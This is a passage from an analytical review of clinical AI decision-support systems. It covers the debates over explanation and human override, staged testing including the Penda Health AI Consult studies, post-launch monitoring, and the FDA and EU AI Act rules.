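Grounding can partly replace interpretability. A pharmacist who checks a metformin dose against the cited guideline does not need to know how the LLM arrived at it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result from a non-medical fact-checking experiment on statements the AI was unsure about. When the AI was right, people who saw only its evidence and search results were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help. When it was wrong, the evidence did not make them less accurate. No other format improved accuracy in one situation without reducing it in the other.

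Checking an AI's output against a guideline works less well for risk estimates. No guideline states the chance that a particular patient will die, so a doctor has no passage to compare with a predicted risk of 30%.

Interpretability can make up for missing grounding if the reader is an expert, as the asthma example shows. It helps a junior doctor less, and it helps nobody when the model has learned a pattern that medicine has not yet studied.

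Human control can make opacity more acceptable. In a review of the debate, Blackman and colleagues find a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all opaque medical AI. A doctor who makes the final decision can weigh the system's output against her own examination and other tests.

However, opacity makes that weighing harder. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that people often need to combine a risk score with facts the model lacks. Suppose software puts a patient's risk of stroke at 12%, and the doctor learns that he has stopped taking his blood thinner. The estimate is too low unless the model has already counted this, in which case raising it would count the same fact twice. With an opaque model, the doctor may not know whether it has been counted.

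Neither of the other properties can fully replace control, as the postcode rule shows.

### The dispute over explanation

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the original model everywhere, it could replace that model. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, the user does not know which 10% it gets wrong.

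A second model built to explain a first can closely match its predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, a second model could reproduce many of COMPAS's predictions using race, even if COMPAS itself used only age and criminal history.

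Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. She finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on structured data such as ages and blood results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it helped the team find faults in the data. Her case is weaker for images, where she acknowledges that deep learning has brought major improvements.

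Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. The paper cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions. The radiologists became more likely to follow the system's correct predictions and to overrule its wrong ones. The experiment compared an opaque system with heat maps to the same kind of system without them, so it supports adding heat maps to such a system but does not answer Rudin's main proposal. Other experiments on explanations have had mixed results.

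Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations offer false reassurance about individual patients and that thorough validation matters more. One of their reasons, according to Cinà, Röber and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), is that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case and fall back on intuition. On this view, explanations are more useful for studying a model's general behaviour.

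In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited a study in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors by a model with a visible formula than the same errors by an opaque one. This is a problem for Rudin too, because the model with the formula could be read without a post-hoc explanation. Ghassemi wanted developers to use transparency for audits and to tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong.

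Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations cannot replace validation but argue that hospitals can use both. They think the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images and less to health records, where a doctor can judge whether glucose or body mass index is a sensible reason for a prediction. They also point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive, and often include unrepresentative patients. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins.

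Another argument against requiring explanations is that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for mood disorders, is still uncertain. Plausible explanations can also mislead. Surgeons following one such theory removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, if doctors accept a drug because trials show that it works, they should accept an opaque model on the same terms and use it only for tasks on which researchers have tested it. Rejecting a more accurate model because nobody can explain it would leave some patients without a correct diagnosis.

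The asthma example can support either this argument or Rudin's. The pattern was real, and it would have been dangerous only if used to decide who needed care. Reading the model exposed the problem, but testing whether the model could safely guide admissions would have exposed it too.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. How an algorithm works also depends on choices people made. Cinà and colleagues compare AI to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because operators need to know how the equipment can fail. They add that doctors should still want to learn why a treatment works.

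Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to explain what justifies trust in an opaque system. Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that a doctor may believe a result if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this comes from four sources:

- tests against known solutions and real data
- checks that the results do not depend on a quirk of the model
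- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

A doctor could trust a program to calculate chemotherapy doses without understanding how it does so, but would need evidence that the program is reliable where it is used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

They also object that if a second program produces a post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map of the first program's reasoning, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program too. This objection does not apply to a model that people can read directly. They reply to Rudin that insisting on such models may defeat the purpose of using AI, but this does little to answer her evidence on structured data.

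Véliz and colleagues find this account inconsistent, because Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues also doubt that the four kinds of evidence would reveal the outdated cancer ratings near the closed factory. They think only randomised trials would reveal them, though a doctor who could read the postcode rule might notice the problem sooner.

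In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose institutional explanations as an alternative to both explaining each decision and relying on accuracy alone. These explain, for example, why developers made particular design choices, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with clinicians. Hatherley and colleagues would combine these with post-hoc explanations, since they do not expect one method to solve every problem that opacity causes.

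All these writers think a system's reliability matters. They disagree about which failures testing will miss and whether a doctor who reads an explanation would catch them. A 2026 position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, also puts performance first. It recommends that developers report results for relevant patient groups and say where predictions are less reliable.

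### Whether overruling a system adds safety

Human review can lower accuracy as well as raise it. Suppose a system is right with probability *a*. Clinicians fix a share *r* of its errors but also overturn a share *o* of its correct outputs. The final accuracy is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)r

This exceeds *a* only if (1 − a)r > ao, which means r/o > a/(1 − a). The table shows how this threshold rises as the system improves.

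| System's accuracy | r must be more than | If clinicians overturn 5% of correct outputs, they must fix more than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times o | 20% of errors |
| 90% | 9 times o | 45% of errors |
| 95% | 19 times o | 95% of errors |
| 99% | 99 times o | Impossible |

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), thirteen clinicians at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums, first without AI and three months later with its predictions. The AI alone got the main diagnosis right 95.0% of the time.

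| Clinicians | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when their own first one had differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Five senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Five junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

Every group did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The senior residents came closest to the AI's accuracy, apparently because they accepted its answers more often than the professors did. Together, the clinicians gave 1,171 correct answers out of 1,300, while copying the AI would have given 1,235. So they must have overturned between 5% and 10% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they fixed. Even at 5%, they would have had to fix nearly all of its errors to match its accuracy.

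The experiment was a poor test of careful review. Clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image and saw no explanations or confidence scores. Yi and colleagues also used only images that two ear specialists had agreed on, excluding ambiguous cases where a clinician's judgement might have mattered more. The images came from the hospital that supplied the training data, so the AI might be less accurate elsewhere. At 80% accuracy, clinicians would break even if they fixed errors at only four times the rate at which they overturned correct answers.

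Other studies also find that people reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions, though the AI still improved overall accuracy. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, reports that people advised by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. It cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that combining people with AI tends to help when the people are better than the AI and to hurt when the AI is better.

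Clinicians also miss errors that match their own first impression. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their view in 5 to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. Explanations did not meaningfully reduce this. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, cardiologists similarly said they would rely on the system if it confirmed their own view, so agreement would reassure them even when both had made the same mistake.

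Review can still improve accuracy if it concentrates on cases where the system is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when its confidence is low. In low-confidence cases, review improves accuracy as long as clinicians fix errors at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they overturn correct outputs. A hospital could encourage overrides in these cases and ask clinicians to get a second opinion before overturning a confident recommendation. This works only if the confidence scores are informative.

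### What average accuracy leaves out

The inequality counts every error equally, but some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose software makes 1,000 dosing recommendations, of which 900 are right. Doctors fix 40 of the 100 errors and overturn 45 of the correct recommendations, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If the 40 errors would have caused serious bleeding and the 45 mistaken overrides each led only to an extra blood test, the doctors still made patients safer. If the harms were reversed, letting doctors override the software would be much worse than the half-point drop suggests.

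Average accuracy can also hide differences in who benefits. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection, where staff used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. Their decisions had smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm alone would have produced. The algorithm-only figures are estimates, and the setting is not clinical, but the result shows that human review can have a benefit that an accuracy score does not measure.

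Responsibility is a separate matter, because a patient harmed by bad advice can hold a doctor accountable but not software. Critics of opaque systems say that doctors cannot fairly answer for reasoning they do not understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. Even Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who want clinicians to keep the final say, think that refusing without good reason to use a tool proven to reduce errors would be a failure of professional responsibility.

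In some decisions, giving reasons matters for its own sake. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses disputes over ending treatment that doctors believe can no longer help. Families often object when nobody makes clear whether treatment is ending because it would fail or because resources are limited. A more accurate prediction of death would not show which reason applies.

Even a reliable prediction may not settle how to treat a patient. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups are putting safety first, and both could accept the same risk estimate.

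People can also disagree with the values built into a recommendation. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system might recommend chemotherapy because it gives longer life more weight than less pain, without the patient or doctor knowing. Durán and Jongsma blame the lack of choice rather than the opacity, and suggest that software should rank several suitable treatments. But the patient still needs to know whether the ranking reflects survival, comfort or something else. Developers could disclose that without making the whole model interpretable.

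### Where the properties conflict

Restricting a model to concepts that doctors can name sometimes lowers its accuracy, as the concept bottleneck experiments showed. Whether that loss matters depends partly on how clinicians use the model. Suppose an opaque model is right for 920 of 1,000 patients and an interpretable one for 900. The table shows what could happen after clinicians review the models' outputs.

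| Model | Errors fixed (r) | Correct outputs overturned (o) | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 20% | 3% | 908 |
| Readable, and reading it helps clinicians spot errors | 50% | 2% | 932 |
| Readable, but reading it reassures clinicians | 10% | 1% | 901 |

A hospital cannot choose between the models by comparing their accuracy alone. The readable model, though less accurate, could lead to better decisions if Rudin is right about how people use such models. But if the false reassurance that worries Ghassemi is common, patients would do better with the opaque one.

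Grounding can conflict with the needs of unusual patients. Guidelines usually rest on studies of groups that may not include anyone with several rare conditions, so a system that follows them closely could give such a patient well-sourced but unsuitable advice. Learned models have a similar weakness. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite image classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages that raised many false alarms on children's wrist X-rays, because growing bones look different. They recommend separate software that warns doctors when a patient differs greatly from the training population.

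Toma and Yusupov also argue that population statistics cannot give the certainty that an individual diagnosis often demands. This is equally true of laboratory tests and a doctor's memory of past patients. Letting doctors depart from a guideline helps patients the guideline does not fit, but it also lets doctors depart from it when they should follow it. A hospital that wants to allow justified exceptions could require a short reason for each one and compare the outcomes.

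Greater control also creates more opportunities for mistakes, because clinicians can introduce one in any value or rule they can edit. Rudin notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each input wrongly 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5% for the five inputs of the CURB-65 pneumonia score. Many of these mistakes would not change the result. Still, NSIDDx makes it easy for clinicians to disagree with its output, which helps only if their edits correct more harmful errors than they introduce. Keeping the original value beside each edit would at least let a colleague notice and reverse a bad one.

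## Testing whole systems and meeting legal requirements

A hospital has to test the software with its own record system and at the pace of its wards, because all three affect whether clinicians' edits remove more errors than they add. Figures for the separate parts are a poor guide to how well the whole system works. Suppose a dosing assistant extracts the right values from 95% of records, finds the right guideline in 95% of searches, and proposes the right dose 95% of the time when it has both. If the errors are independent, every step goes right for only about 86% of patients (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A rule checker or an alert doctor may catch some of the errors.

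Connecting the parts of a system can also create faults that none of them has alone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. An LLM checked the patient's record whenever a clinician finished a section, and serious concerns appeared in a pop-up. During testing, the software treated closing a pop-up as finishing the section, even though the clinician was still typing in it. The LLM then checked the half-written notes, which could trigger another pop-up and repeat the cycle. Testing the LLM on complete notes would not have revealed this problem.

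### Removing parts and planting errors

Researchers can measure what each part of a system contributes by removing it and seeing what changes, which is called an ablation study. In an assistant for apixaban doses, the parts could be a retriever that finds guideline passages, an LLM that proposes a dose, a rule checker that compares the dose with the label, and a step where the clinician can edit the extracted values before placing the order.

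The hospital writes 1,000 cases for which a panel of pharmacists has agreed on the right dose. It plants an error in 100 of them and leaves the rest sound, so that participants have no reason to distrust every answer. The errors should enter at different points:

- a weight of 85 kg in the record instead of 58 kg
- an outdated leaflet among the documents
- a wrong dose in place of the LLM's proposal
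- a checker rule with the creatinine limit mistyped as 2.5 instead of 1.5

Each clinician gets a random mix of cases and versions of the system and never sees the same case twice. In the version without editing, clinicians can accept or reject a dose but cannot correct the values it is based on. Another group of clinicians uses only their normal references, to test whether the software helps at all.

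The main result is the number of wrong doses that participants order. The pharmacists grade each wrong dose by the harm it would do, without knowing which version produced it. A correct dose with an irrelevant citation does not count as an error. The hospital also records whether the checker or the clinician detected each planted error, how often either objected to a correct dose, and how long each case took. The results in the table are invented.

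| Version | Wrong doses per 1,000 cases | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 12 | 75 seconds |
| Without retrieval | 14 | 60 seconds |
| Without the rule checker | 30 | 70 seconds |
| Without clinician editing | 20 | 55 seconds |
| Without retrieval or the rule checker | 70 | 65 seconds |
| Normal references only | 40 | 120 seconds |

Retrieval and the checker catch many of the same errors. Removing retrieval from the full system adds only two wrong doses, but removing it when the checker is already gone adds 40. A hospital that dropped retrieval to save 15 seconds would therefore depend heavily on the checker. Testing the system by removing only one part at a time would not reveal this. The difference between 12 and 14 wrong doses could also easily be due to chance in 1,000 cases, and measuring an effect that small would take many more.

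Planted errors are limited to those somebody thought of, so the hospital should add mistakes the system has actually made, including ones that looked convincing.

Benchmark accuracy cannot replace such a test, because a benchmark usually gives the LLM complete and correct information and leaves out the user. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored much higher alone than physicians did when using it. Users cannot report errors they failed to notice in satisfaction surveys, so a system that misleads them could still get excellent ratings.

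### From old records to live patients

Written cases still differ from a working clinic, so developers usually move toward live use in stages. Research groups have drawn up reporting guidelines for most of these stages, each a checklist of what a paper should describe.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | Reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The system runs on past records | Whether its outputs match known outcomes | TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy |
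| Silent running | It processes live patients, but nobody sees the output | Whether it copes with data as they arrive, and how many alerts it would raise | TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI |
| Early live study | A few clinicians use it under close supervision | How people use it and what new hazards appear | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who works with it | Whether patients do better | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |
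| Monitoring | The hospital tracks it in routine use | Whether it still works | No equivalent in this family |

*Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial, points out that a retrospective test cannot show whether the variables a model needs are available when the clinician has to decide. This is true even when the test uses another hospital's patients. NEURON, for example, uses diagnosis codes from the whole hospital stay. Silent running would reveal the problem on the first day, because the codes would not be available yet. It cannot show how clinicians would respond to the output, which an early live study is meant to test. According to the editorial, most articles in the collection it introduces did not address silent running or prospective trials.

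Following a reporting checklist makes a study easier to judge, but the study may still be unsound. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, testing and reporting decision support, and warns that researchers may use reporting guidelines as a substitute for methods where no methodological framework exists. None of the reporting guidelines in the review required input from clinical experts.

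### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda went through most of these stages. Its clinics rely on clinical officers, who treat patients of every age after three years of academic training and a supervised internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced decision trees for some common conditions. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but the trees covered only a narrow range of problems. In 2024, Penda added an LLM tool that clinicians opened by clicking a button. They used it in about 60% of visits.

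AI Consult, the version that Korom and colleagues studied, runs automatically. When a clinician leaves a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o with a prompt that includes Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety risk, which the clinician must read and acknowledge but does not have to act on.

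From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups it describes add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
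|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These numbers imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits instead, the reductions looked larger, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment.

The physicians rated clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

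Several problems appeared only in working clinics. By watching clinicians work, Penda's staff learned that responses slowed badly when many of them used the tool at once. Engineers rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, so a warning about the prescription came too late.

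Penda ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access so it could measure whether the others were acting on the warnings. It tracked the share of visits in which the last check was still red. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the warnings than for those who could not. The warnings were mostly sound, so Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, and the share dropped substantially.

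The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have become more careful, or they may have learned what in a note triggers a warning. A hospital that rewards staff for clearing red warnings needs to check patients' health separately to know which happened.

### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

A later randomised trial included that check. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because a clinician who has read the AI's advice on one patient may apply it to the next.

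This choice means the trial needs more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. With *m* patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ between their results, a trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. At about 91 patients per clinician, even a correlation of 0.01 would nearly double the number needed.

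The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw rates were slightly better without the AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result favoured the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The reversal may be due to the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the group without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

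Experts rated the AI group's records more highly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. These better-rated decisions did not lead to a detectable improvement in health. Any improvement would have been hard to detect because few treatments fail in primary care whatever the clinician does, Penda's standards were already high, and the trial was only large enough to detect a larger effect. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

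Low uptake may also have reduced the benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 484 of those must have involved clinicians who followed some or all of the advice, so much of the problem seems to be that clinicians followed advice only partly. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for using the tool.

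Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The LLM cost about $0.04 per patient, and antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group. Reviewers linked none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the tool, but a trial of this size could miss a rare harm. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that the results apply to one version of the model, and that newer versions may do better.

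In the earlier study, every clinician with AI Consult who answered the survey said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. It may have improved their decisions, but their answers could not predict whether there would be fewer treatment failures in the later trial.

### Monitoring after launch

A system can get worse after launch even if nobody changes it. Suppose a laboratory switches its creatinine reports from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre. A normal result would read 80 instead of 0.9, and a checker with a limit of 1.5 would flag every patient as having poor kidney function. Patients who meet one other condition, such as being over 80 years old, would get half the dose they need.

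*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends tracking calibration, results for subgroups of patients, missing values and how often clinicians override the system. Some of these figures are available within hours, while a stroke caused by too low a dose may take months to appear. Suppose the checker normally objects to about 100 of 2,000 proposals a month, or 5%. Chance alone would rarely move the count outside 71 to 129, three standard deviations either side. The switch in units would push it far beyond that range, and staff could then look for the cause. A steady count would not rule out a problem, since the checker could be objecting to proposals for the wrong patients.

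Hospitals have little agreed guidance on such limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, leaves to future research the questions of which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a system when confirmed diagnoses arrive late or rarely.

The role of clinicians after launch is also unclear. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The article does not name the review, its authors or its journal, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. The title also overstates the finding, because a hospital may have oversight that a study doesn't describe. Published accounts of at least one deployment, Penda, describe how clinical leaders reviewed outputs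 and followed up safety reports.

Evans gives firmer support for a similar concern. Evans found that none of the 32 frameworks suggested involving clinicians in surveillance after a product reaches the market. A developer could follow any of them and still have no plan for responding when a nurse notices that the software has started to recommend half doses.

### The four US criteria

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much of the software for diagnosis and treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes a decision support function from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but is not legally binding. This guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January.

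| Criterion | Example that fits | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The function does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor | Using a potassium result from the record | Measuring a nodule on a CT scan |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Matching a patient's record to a guideline | Relying on data with no accepted link to the condition |
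| 3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Ranking treatment options for a doctor | Advising patients directly |
| 4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it | Showing the inputs, the sources and any missing values | Supporting an emergency decision that leaves no time for review |

A function has to meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device. CLEAR and XpertCausal analyse X-rays, so in clinical use they would be devices even if their concepts were easy to read. One product can also combine device and non-device functions.

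The fourth criterion combines interpretability, grounding and controllability. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the general method behind a recommendation, which could include its logic. They should also describe the data behind the software and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether these apply to the patient. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This is meant to let clinicians rely on their own judgement, even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary.

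For the apixaban assistant, this would mean showing the dosing rule and the values it used, so that the doctor could work out the dose without having to trust the LLM.

The criterion is narrower than the three properties in some respects. A description of the general method need not accurately explain how an LLM reached a particular answer. The FDA's recommendations protect the doctor's freedom to disagree, but they do not include letting a hospital edit the rules. The criterion also concerns what developers intend the software to enable, so a developer could supply everything on the list without knowing how many errors clinicians catch.

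An article in BMJ Future Health (2026) questions whether regulators on both sides of the Atlantic can rely on clinicians to supervise opaque software while caring for patients.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Software that gives one specific instruction does not meet the third criterion, because it may direct the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. Under the January guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents* notes that this policy does not mean the software meets the third criterion, and that the agency could change the policy.

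The apixaban assistant would probably benefit, because the label gives one dose for a particular patient. How the assistant presents that dose could matter, because the FDA counts warnings about drug interactions and allergies as support for a decision, while a program that blocked the order outright might count as replacing the doctor's judgement.

The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Greenberg Traurig reports that the agency moved this point from the third criterion to the fourth. The FDA's examples show that a change in timing can turn similar software into a device the agency intends to regulate.

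| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | Remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicting that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Choosing between conservative care and a surgeon for chronic low back pain | Choosing a care pathway for back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

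A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within the hour would therefore probably be a device, even with a clear explanation and good sources.

FDA clearance does not show that a device improves patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found registered prospective trials for 34 of the devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Registry searches may miss some studies, and software that measures heart size may not need a survival trial. Even so, a hospital that buys a cleared product will usually have to find out for itself whether its patients benefit.

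### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an outside body. If the software uses AI, that requirement also makes it high-risk under the EU AI Act. A doctor's ability to check the advice can exempt software in the United States, but not in the EU. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the apixaban checker by itself would probably fall outside the Act. If the checker were attached to an LLM, the combined system would fall within it.

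Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients.

Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

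- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Under Article 26, hospitals must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. As written, this addresses nominal control better than the FDA's fourth criterion, because a reviewer with no authority to stop a prescription would not satisfy Article 26. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a case or a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Hospitals could show that their oversight works by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors.

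None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and on 2 December 2027 for other uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, including the triage of emergency patients.

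The duties could change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could then introduce similar requirements through medical device law. Until the new duties start, developers must still follow the existing device rules, which require them to provide clinical evidence and to monitor products after they go on sale.
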